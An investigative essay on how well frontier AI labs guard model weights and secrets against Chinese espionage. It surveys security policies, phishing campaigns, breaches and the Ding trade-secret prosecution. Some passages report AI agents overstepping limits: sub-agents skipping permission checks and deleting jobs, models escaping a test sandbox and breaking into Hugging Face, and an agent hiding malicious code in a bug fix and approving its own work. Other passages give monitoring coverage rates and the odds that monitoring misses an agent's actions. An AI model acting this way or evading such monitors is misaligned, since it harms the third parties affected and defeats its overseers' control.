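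Their most striking example was an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. They blacked out the method, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would work. The long outage is easier to believe, because China makes many of the essential parts, and some have waiting lists of several years.

But that example concerns sabotage, while TIME's headline is about espionage. Being able to cut a building's power does not give an attacker access to the files inside. The Harrises had also learned from officials and data-centre operators of one attack that stole intellectual property from a top American company's AI data centre. The article does not identify the company, the thief or the stolen material, which may not have included a model.

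Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies gave TIME a better argument. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already stolen intellectual property from Nvidia, and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable than they are. This supports the view that a state could get into a lab, and it doesn't depend on any secret incident.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025, and what it left out

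Anthropic published the fullest account of any lab's defences in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. To access the weights, an employee now had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company laptops would run only approved software. Anthropic was also starting to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, though it called these limits preliminary.

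By then 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or something close to it, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent the company had expected to need. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic also held several standard certificates, such as ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages information security. These certificates are evidence of well-organised routine security, but they do not show that a company could stop a foreign intelligence service.

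Anthropic's security standard covers attacks by criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state hackers who attack many targets at once with known techniques. It excludes attacks by states that single out Anthropic and by about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can exploit flaws nobody else knows about.

Anthropic made the exclusion because it designed ASL-3 to stop people with little expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It expected its tests to confirm that a state would gain little from a stolen model for that purpose. That reasoning makes sense for weapons, but it doesn't cover how much a Chinese AI developer would gain from the theft.

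Anthropic also excluded what it called sophisticated insiders, a term it defines by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) page, the company widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

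Access controls may still stop employees with access to the weights from stealing them, since two-party approval constrains honest and dishonest employees alike. But Anthropic was no longer promising that the controls would do so, and these employees are the people a spy would most like to recruit.

### What the other labs have said

OpenAI tightened its security that year too. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted which employees could see or discuss sensitive projects, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection, and begun to block outside connections unless someone approved them. These changes address Aschenbrenner's complaint that labs did almost nothing to limit which employees knew which secrets. The report does not show how well the changes worked, but it supports OpenAI's statement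 to TIME that the criticisms of its security were out of date.

Most big developers now publish a safety policy that covers security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The companies write these policies themselves, and they differ in how clearly they identify the attackers they expect to stop.

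xAI was fairly specific in its risk management framework of August 2025, stating that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief with no state behind him. Meta's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. For its most dangerous models, Meta promised protection against theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. At the time Meta gave away the weights of its main models, so it had less reason to worry about theft than its rivals.

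Google DeepMind has revised its framework several times. In February 2025 it added a recommended security level for each dangerous capability (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), dates from April. Recommending the security a dangerous model will need is useful, but it doesn't show outsiders what protection the company has already installed. The term "status quo" was ambiguous for the same reason.

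| Lab | Date | Attackers it says it can withstand | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Names none; lists industry-standard controls as the "status quo" | Company's own statement |
| Meta | February 2025 | Names none; promises what is feasible and practicable | Company's own statement |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Named none in its reply to TIME | A committee of its own board oversees security |
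| Anthropic | May 2025 | Criminals, corporate spies, insiders without access to the weights, untargeted state attacks | Outside auditors reviewed an early design and certified general practices |
| xAI | August 2025 | Motivated thieves without a state behind them | Company's own statement |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Criminals, political hackers and corporate spies | A METR employee tested its monitoring of AI agents, not its defences against theft |

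None of the labs in the table claims that it can withstand a state that specifically targets it. None of the checks had an outsider with full access try to steal the weights and publish the result. Anthropic hires outside specialists to attack its systems, but it does not publish their findings in enough detail for others to judge its security.

### What Anthropic conceded in August 2026

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic can speak with authority only about its own security, so its claim about its rivals is an inference, though RAND's experts would mostly have agreed with it.

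In 2025 Anthropic excluded states because it thought a stolen model would do little to help them make weapons. By 2026 it said it could not keep the most capable of them out. It also expected the problem to get worse, for three reasons. It was renting computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others. Attackers' abilities were improving faster than defences. And as labs made it harder to copy a model through its public interface, stealing the weights became more attractive by comparison.

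The last of these arguments counts against treating distillation and theft as one problem. If a Chinese company can learn what it needs by questioning Claude, it has less reason to break in. A lab that stops distillation may therefore need to strengthen its other defences at the same time.

Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its weights, including limits on outgoing data and hourly identity checks for staff with privileged access. It attached caveats to six of them but blacked out the caveats and didn't say which six they applied to. Blacking them out is sensible, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but outsiders therefore can't tell how much to rely on any one control.

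Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have asked for an outside review of the company's risk report, but Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that it did not. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and published the model's review of the report. That review may have caught mistakes, but it was not independent of Anthropic.

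Anthropic's security drive that spring had already shown how much room for improvement there was. In its August account of the work, the company wrote that its exposure had been "growing faster than our defenses". The results it listed included setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. These are major improvements, but they also imply that some of Anthropic's clusters allowed outgoing traffic by default for most of a year after ASL-3 took effect.

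### What went wrong in 2026

The labs' failures this year are a better guide to their security than their policies are. None of the following cases is known to have involved a spy, but a spy could have used some of the same weaknesses.

In April, contractors misused an API key they had obtained through a flaw in a data-collection platform, not by breaking into Anthropic's network. They worked for outside suppliers, so a lab's security depends partly on its suppliers.

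Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with Anthropic's models while the filters against biological weapons were switched off by mistake. Only the suppliers that employed them had vetted them. If each contractor had a one in ten thousand chance of misusing that access, Anthropic should have expected about five to do so. A later review of the surviving transcripts found no worrying misuse. The contractors had no access to weights, so this was not a near miss for theft. But the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for eleven months. A similar mistake in a system for detecting data theft could hide a theft for just as long.

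An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a loosely defined task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. The company found out because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. If an agent had quietly copied files instead, staff might have had no reason to investigate. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no log that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents.

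Anthropic's automatic monitoring of its own AI agents also had wide gaps. rud.is reports that the monitoring covered a quarter of the riskier actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic. At that lower rate, if the checks are random, the monitor has about an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one request from an agent that makes 100, and about an 86 per cent chance if the agent makes 1,000. The METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

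At OpenAI, the models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped from a sealed test environment by using a previously unknown software flaw. Finding such flaws used to suggest that an attacker was well funded. OpenAI had built the environment to contain these models, and an attacker using equally capable models might find flaws in its other defences. But a different system guards the weights, and OpenAI has not reported that the models got near the weights.

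In July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with various models, giving them internet access and removing their usual safeguards. In ten runs, models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source software project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account to approve its own work. Harris and Harris had warned that AI researchers rely heavily on insecure open-source software, so malicious code planted this way could end up on a lab's computers.

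The year's other, more ordinary failures included the accidental release of Claude Code's source code, which shows careless procedures at Anthropic but not a weakness an intruder could use. The recorder that an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid in a conference room is more worrying, because limits on file access don't prevent someone from recording conversations. The public knows about that case only because somebody found the device.

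Most of these details come from Anthropic's own disclosures. They do not show that its security is worse than its rivals', because a lab that publishes 186 pages on its risks will look more accident-prone than one that publishes a paragraph.

### The labs have more to lose

The labs' defences have improved since 2024, but so have the models they protect. Anthropic told Axios that it trains experimental models it never intends to sell, including one it calls Model 2 that is stronger than its public models (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A thief can't access an unreleased model by opening an account, so copying it would require breaking in or recruiting an insider.

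A lab's models may also make discoveries that are worth stealing. For example, if a model found a mathematical weakness in the encryption that protects internet traffic, intelligence services would want the method so they could read other people's messages. China would then have a reason to break into the lab even if Lohn is right that it is not racing to build the most capable AI.

A method like that would probably be much easier to steal than a model, because a mathematical idea may fit on a few pages or in someone's memory. ASL-3 covers only model weights. Anthropic says other parts of its security programme protect the rest of its intellectual property, but it has published much less about them.

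### How the two claims stand in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's comparison of lab security to a startup's is out of date for Anthropic's model weights. The company has documented its controls in detail, and outside auditors have certified its ordinary security practices. The comparison is probably out of date for OpenAI and Google DeepMind too, though this is inferred from press reports and Google's long experience. xAI and Meta have published too little to tell. The comparison may still be fair for algorithmic secrets at some labs, because the public documents are mostly about weights.

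RAND's claim has held up better. Anthropic has documented that it cannot stop the best state hackers, and there is no sign that any rival has done better.

The labs are exposed to more than top state operations. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not aim to stop any state that specifically targets the company. The standard therefore leaves out both the ordinary state operations in RAND's fourth tier and the rare top-priority ones in its fifth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security of roughly SL4, the level meant to stop those ordinary operations, for any developer whose models could replace its research staff or the few experts able to design new biological weapons. The company presents this as a goal for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to it alone, because a lab that stopped to build the defences might fall behind less careful rivals.

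A leading state can run far more fourth-tier operations than fifth-tier ones, so China might be able to steal a model without making any American lab a top priority.

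## Intrusions and phishing attempts on the public record

Even if a determined state could get into a frontier lab, it may not have tried. The best-documented attempt by suspected Chinese hackers to get into one was a handful of emails to OpenAI staff in May 2024, which the company says it blocked. Someone broke into an OpenAI staff forum in 2023, but the company believed the hacker was a private individual.

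News reports often fail to distinguish between attempted intrusions, successful intrusions, and thefts of something valuable. The cases below are the best known, but there are probably others, because companies and security firms publish only some of what they find.

### The emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user emailed a small number of OpenAI employees to ask for help with a problem. The email had an attachment called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the shortcut inside would have seen a document listing apparent ChatGPT error messages while hidden code installed SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan that lets an outsider control a computer, take screenshots and copy files.

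The first account, the email security company Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, does not name the victim but describes fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to "a single leading US-based artificial intelligence organization". The sender wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel". Proofpoint thought the likely aim was to get non-public information about generative AI.

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), published that October, describes an attack on the company's staff with the same month, malware and file name as the attack in the previous report. The two reports almost certainly describe one attack, so a count of reports would include it twice. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, wrote that OpenAI's announcement was "reigniting concerns" about theft by Beijing, but the attack was five months old by then.

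Proofpoint was cautious about who was responsible. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an old and widely available trojan that Chinese-speaking hackers often use. The security company Cisco Talos had found signs in 2023 that SugarGh0st's operators worked in Chinese, and Proofpoint found the same signs in the group's earlier campaigns. Proofpoint had no other intelligence to support the attribution, and it called the group UNK_SweetSpecter, using a prefix for hackers it has not yet observed enough to classify. OpenAI described the group only as "suspected China-based".

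Hackers who speak Chinese do not necessarily work for the Chinese government. Cisco Talos later wrote that the attack on AI specialists showed "wider adoption" of SugarGh0st against different kinds of organisation. When more hackers use a tool, it is harder to tell from the tool who is behind any one attack.

The choice of victims is better evidence that a state was involved. Proofpoint had seen only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns, and the targets included an American telecoms company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. An intelligence service would be interested in all of them, while a criminal gang would probably have picked richer victims and sent more emails. The attack on OpenAI's staff is documented, and it is fair to infer that Chinese spies carried it out. The inference that Beijing ordered this particular attack is weaker.

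Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about American plans to limit China's access to generative AI, and suggested that such limits might lead Chinese hackers to target people who had the technology. That may be true in general, but the Reuters report probably did not prompt this attack. Proofpoint's list of malicious files shows that it first saw the zip file on 8 May, so the attackers would have had to read the news, write the email and send it within hours.

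SweetSpecter is easy to confuse with Diplomatic Specter, a Chinese spying campaign against governments in the Middle East, Africa and Asia that the security company Palo Alto Networks named in May 2024. One of that campaign's hacking tools was also called SweetSpecter. OpenAI may have confused the two itself, since it wrote that its attackers had previously focused on political targets in the same three regions, but Proofpoint did not describe them that way. The Harrises cite the attack on OpenAI among their public cases. Neither OpenAI nor Proofpoint attributed it to Diplomatic Specter, and doing so could credit the attackers with another group's record of spying on governments.

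OpenAI said its security systems stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate inboxes. But the attackers also emailed some employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters do not normally protect. OpenAI called the attacks "failed attempts" without explaining what happened to those messages. There is no evidence that any employee opened the file, but opening it on a home computer might have given the attackers passwords or private conversations.

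The attack also required few resources. The hackers used a free email account, an old type of trojan and mostly public addresses, and Proofpoint did not consider their methods technically sophisticated. The attack therefore does not show whether China had made OpenAI one of its top targets. A competent criminal could have done the same, and a well-funded spy has no reason to use an advanced tool before trying a simple one.

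OpenAI learned who had sent the emails only because an outside source told it. Its filters would have blocked them anyway, but without the tip the company might have treated them as ordinary spam. Labs probably block other spies' emails without finding out who sent them, so the number of known attempts is almost certainly lower than the actual number.

### The forum breach of 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The public learned of this more than a year later from a *New York Times* investigation, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

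The break-in is well established. In Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had told its board and staff the year before. What the hacker took is known only from the two unnamed people. If they are right, OpenAI lost some algorithmic secrets, though they did not say which ones or how valuable they were. The value to a rival would depend on what the forum posts contained, since a post explaining why an experiment worked might reveal much more than one about a routine computer problem.

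OpenAI's executives did not see the breach as a national security matter because they believed a private individual was responsible and knew of no link to a foreign government. They did not publish their reasons for believing this, and they did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, which might have recognised the hacker's methods from other cases. The lack of a known link is weaker evidence if nobody with access to intelligence records looked for one. The executives may well have been right, but outsiders have no evidence beyond the executives' own account.

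The breach therefore isn't evidence of Chinese theft, although The Star reports that it made some employees worry about China. It does support Aschenbrenner's complaint that OpenAI protected its research badly. If the hacker acted alone, someone with far fewer resources than a state was able to read OpenAI researchers' internal discussions. This was evidently the "major security incident" after which Aschenbrenner took his memo to the board. OpenAI disputes his account of what followed and has said that raising those concerns "did not lead to his separation" from the company.

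### The phishing of AI policy experts

Another group of hackers, which Proofpoint calls TA419, has targeted people who study AI policy. On 8 July 2026 it began sending emails in the name of Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House science office. It later posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign-policy expert. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the hackers as "China-aligned", a phrase that does not name a Chinese agency.

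Markovic (2026), in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*, explains how the attack worked:

1. The first email contained nothing harmful. It invited the target to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate report, neither of which existed.
2. If the target replied, the hackers sent a link to what looked like a shared folder on Microsoft's OneDrive.
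3. Clicking on a document opened a fake login window. The hackers' software passed whatever the target typed to Microsoft's real servers, including any one-time code.
4. Microsoft then accepted the login, and the software was designed to copy the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in. With the cookie, the hackers could open the account without logging in again.

This is more capable than the attack on OpenAI because it can defeat the one-time codes that many organisations rely on. But at least one target, former White House official Alex Engler, said the email he received "felt slightly, nebulously off", according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He checked with others in the field and realised that the sender was not Parker.

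Proofpoint saw fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations. The targets included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The company thought this suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". Parker agreed, and said it was "not surprising" that someone might want to know what AI policy people were planning. China has long denied that it spies through hacking.

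The evidence for Chinese involvement comes from the malware, the internet addresses and the choice of targets, which matched what Chinese intelligence usually wants to know. The malware and addresses are independent evidence, but reasoning from the targets becomes circular if someone uses them to show that the hackers are Chinese and then cites the same attack to show what China wants. Proofpoint had watched the group since at least 2025, and the group's earlier targets included American and Japanese think tanks and defence contractors, so the attribution does not depend only on the targeting of AI experts.

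Some coverage presented this as an attack on AI companies. The headline of Greig (2026), *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, names AI firms as targets, but Greig reports that the targets worked for universities, think tanks and law firms. An analyst who advises Congress on chip exports, for example, does not normally have copies of a frontier lab's research.

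In February 2026 the hackers also posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on "Military Integration of Claude". Newspapers were widely covering the dispute over the American military's use of Claude, so the hackers needed no inside knowledge to write that email. An account stolen from an analyst could later help them write a convincing message to someone at a lab, but that would be a separate attack.

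### When the lab is not the victim

Many incidents cited as evidence of theft from AI companies involve Chinese hackers *using* those companies' products. SweetSpecter both targeted OpenAI and used ChatGPT. While investigating the emails, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that ran on the same infrastructure. Their owners had asked about known software flaws, how to attack a car manufacturer's systems, and what to name an attachment so filters would not block it. OpenAI thought ChatGPT had given them nothing they could not have found elsewhere.

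A year later, OpenAI (2025) banned another set of accounts. Their users overlapped with two known hacking groups, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and used ChatGPT for phishing and for writing scripts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code. These cases show that Chinese hackers are active and find American AI useful, but in each one the hackers were customers of the lab who attacked other organisations.

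An AI company can detect this misuse much more easily than a break-in, because the hackers type their plans into its own product, where it can read them. Someone who breaks into its network tries to leave no trace. Threat reports from AI companies will therefore contain many cases of misuse and few break-ins, even if break-ins are fairly common.

Other hostile acts involve no intrusion. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert propaganda campaign of Chinese origin against OpenAI and new American data centres. The campaign played on worries about electricity prices and local disruption. OpenAI found no sign that it had spread much beyond the campaign's own accounts. Opposition to data centres might slow an American lab down, but it doesn't give China the lab's technology.

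The warnings also cite successful break-ins at cloud and telephone companies. In the case the Harrises cited, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023 to read American officials' email. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA said that Chinese state hackers had broken into several American telecoms companies, stolen call records, and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

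These intrusions are much more serious than any publicly known at a frontier lab. They are good evidence for RAND's view that a capable state could get into such a lab, since Microsoft and the telephone companies also spend heavily on security. A cloud company's systems might also offer a route to the labs that rent its computers. But in both cases the hackers were after officials' communications, and nobody has shown that they used their access to copy a model.

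American officials have had good opportunities to report a break-in at a lab. The NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory in September 2026 about distillation, which Chinese companies carried out through accounts, resellers and cloud services. That November, the House Homeland Security Committee listed five main findings, on the spread of Chinese models in America, the reasons for it, the copying of American capabilities, Beijing's support for open models and the risks of using them. The findings did not include a Chinese break-in at a frontier lab. That omission is some evidence against a known major theft, since the committee wanted to show how much China had taken from American AI. However, the report has a classified annex, and a theft that the government was still investigating would be more likely to appear there.

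In December, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at that level, according to Mehta. Her assessment concerns how well the companies could resist an attack and does not report a new theft.

### What the cases add up to

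| Case | Who was responsible | Attempt | Confirmed entry | Confirmed loss of algorithmic secrets | Confirmed loss of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, early 2023 | A private individual, OpenAI believed | Yes | Yes | Some, according to two unnamed people | None |
| OpenAI staff, May 2024 | Suspected China-based group | Yes | None | None | None |
| AI policy experts, February and July 2026 | China-aligned group | Yes, but not on a lab | None reported | None reported | None reported |
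| **Total linked to China and aimed at a lab** | | **1** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The table leaves out insiders whom prosecutors have charged and claims that outsiders can't check. Those claims include the thefts Gladstone's sources described, one of them from an AI data centre, and the White House's reported suspicions about Mythos. If any of these claims is right, the totals are too low, and the data-centre case could add both an entry and a loss.

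One failed attempt is very little evidence for the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every lab. But successful spies would try to avoid detection, so the table may not include their intrusions.

### What silence is worth

How reassuring the lack of public cases should be depends on how often such thefts come to light. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that China has stolen a lab's secrets can picture 100 equally likely worlds, with a theft in 50 of them.

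If the chance of a theft is 50 per cent, a theft occurs in 50 of 100 equally likely cases. If 20 per cent of thefts become public, 40 of the 50 stay hidden. Outsiders then hear of no theft in 90 cases, 40 of which include one, so the absence of reports lowers the estimated chance of a theft only from 50 to 44 per cent. If 80 per cent of thefts become public, only 10 stay hidden. Outsiders then hear of no theft in 60 cases, 10 of which include one, and the estimated chance falls to 17 per cent.

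In general, if *p* is the chance of a theft before considering the silence and *s* is the chance that a theft would have become public, then:

chance of a theft, given silence = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

This assumes that nobody reports a theft that did not happen. People who start from different estimates can hear the same silence and still disagree:

| Starting estimate | If 20 per cent of thefts surface | If 80 per cent surface |
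|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 8 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 44 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 88 per cent | 64 per cent |

Someone who started out 90 per cent sure that a theft had occurred, as the Harrises seem to have been, should still think it more likely than not, even if most thefts become public. But that conclusion depends on how good the reasons were for starting at 90 per cent.

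Nobody knows the value of *s* for AI labs, because measuring it would require counting the thefts that never came to light. RAND's experts said that most of the top state attacks they knew of had stayed secret, which suggests that *s* is low, but they were describing attacks on all kinds of targets.

The OpenAI cases show how much public knowledge of a breach depends on what the company does. OpenAI told its staff about the forum breach in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The news came out about 15 months later, when two people talked to reporters. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a recorder in one of its offices around 30 September 2026. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI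 conference room* (2026) shows that the charges against an engineer were public within two weeks. A criminal charge usually makes a case public, but a company that never calls the police can keep a loss secret as long as its staff stay quiet.

A theft becomes public only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. If a lab notices 40 per cent of thefts and half of those are disclosed, 20 per cent become public. For 80 per cent to become public, both rates would have to be about 90 per cent. That looks too high for either rate, since Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its filters were off and OpenAI chose not to disclose the 2023 breach. Security companies and American spies may notice thefts that a lab misses, but they may not publish what they find either. The chance that a single careful theft by a state becomes public is probably closer to 20 per cent than to 80.

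Labs may have become more willing to report a theft. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the *New York Times* that it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else had the company's latest technology. By 2026 Anthropic was withholding models because it thought them dangerous, and a company that loses a dangerous model has more reason to call the FBI. But investigations take time, and some spies go undetected for more than a year, so a lack of reports from the past few months is weaker evidence that no theft occurred than a lack of reports from 2024.

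The lack of publicly known thefts is much stronger evidence against the claim that China steals from the labs all the time. If each theft has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that ten separate thefts all stay hidden is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. For twenty thefts it is about 1 per cent. Someone who initially thought ten thefts and none were equally likely should, given that none has become public, put the chance of ten at about 10 per cent.

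The thefts might not be separate, though. A spy who found one way to copy files undetected could use it repeatedly, and ten thefts made that way might be nearly as hard to discover as one. Andreessen's "nightly downloads" would require a method that kept working through hundreds of nights of copying and several rounds of security improvements, without anyone who discovered it telling a reporter.

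## What prosecuted trade-secret thefts show

A court has convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who took AI secrets from the company while planning a business in China. He uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. There is no public record of Chinese hackers getting into a frontier lab. Aschenbrenner called Ding's arrest "probably just the tip of the iceberg", and the Harrises also cited the case. It is their best evidence of an actual theft, but several accounts of it claim more than prosecutors proved.

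### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that lets its data centres run AI efficiently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets he took into seven categories. Four concern hardware, including the design of Google's own AI chip (the TPU) and the machines that hold thousands of chips. The other three concern the software that makes the chips work together.

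Ding took plans for the supercomputers on which Google trains its models. The plans could have helped a Chinese developer get more out of a limited supply of chips. None of the categories of stolen material includes model weights or a training recipe.

Ding copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors charged 105 of them as trade secrets. A defence expert testified that nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from those 105. The jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but it did not have to decide whether they were enough to build a supercomputer.

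Ding could also share what he remembered. In August 2022, the chairman of a Chinese start-up asked him about Google's internal library and invited him to describe it to the start-up's engineers. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reports that Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China and added that the confidentiality rules covered documents but not what an employee knew after leaving. The trial did not establish what he told the engineers.

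### How Google missed it for 19 months

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020, and six companies had shown little interest in him. In May 2022 he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and on 21 May he made his first uploads. The next month Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He left in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to make software for running large clusters of AI chips.

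He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. A member of Google's security team testified that pasting removed details that the company's monitoring software relied on, such as the names of authors and folders. The software records about six million uploads and downloads a day.

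In 2023 Ding got Zhisuan into MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups. Prosecutors said he did this partly by naming a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and setting up a fake email account in the man's name. That November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A company document from the same month included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

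Google had a system meant to raise an alarm when an employee's badge and computer were in different places. In December 2023 an intern scanned Ding's badge in California while Ding was in China, and Google did not notice. The company did find that Ding had uploaded another 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video, accepted a signed statement that he had deleted everything, and closed the case.

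About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google staff searched Ding's records only after that, and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Google might never have found the main uploads if Ding had not promoted himself on stage, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft.

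This counts in favour of Aschenbrenner's low opinion of lab security, since he thought Google's was probably the best.

### Whether he stole for China

The indictment charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft, one for each category of trade secret, and seven counts of economic espionage over the same categories. On 29 January 2026 the jury found him guilty on all fourteen counts after about three hours (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

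Chhabria ruled before the trial that economic espionage under American law does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors only had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. The original verdict therefore did not show that a government directed the theft, and prosecutors could not sustain even the weaker claim about Ding's intent or knowledge.

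The biggest difficulty was that Ding had finished the main uploads by the spring of 2023, but most of the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. He met a state-owned investment group in Shanghai and officials of a development zone in Chongqing, and in December he applied to a government talent programme. Chhabria did not think a jury could infer from those meetings what Ding had intended months earlier. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

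Prosecutors replied that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking state customers. The judge said they had not argued at trial that this download was itself a theft. The acquittal therefore depended partly on how prosecutors presented the case and does not show that Ding was unwilling to help the Chinese government.

The trial record does not support the America First Policy Institute's claim that Ding worked with Chinese intelligence officers. The indictment names no intelligence officer or service. Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep evidence out of court to protect their sources, but the prosecutors needed to prove a link to the Chinese state, so they had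 a strong reason to use any evidence of one.

After the verdict, an FBI official made a similar leap, saying in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government". The think tank FDD used almost the same words in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). The first charges, in March 2024, were closer to what the evidence later showed. The US attorney said Ding was working "to enrich himself and two companies" in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In June 2026, Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)).

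It is also unclear whether or how Ding used the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. But Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports that they argued he uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical details. They also said that a demonstration video he sent to MiraclePlus showed Google's technology, not his own, which would mean he disclosed at least a little of it.

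On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports disagree on his fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

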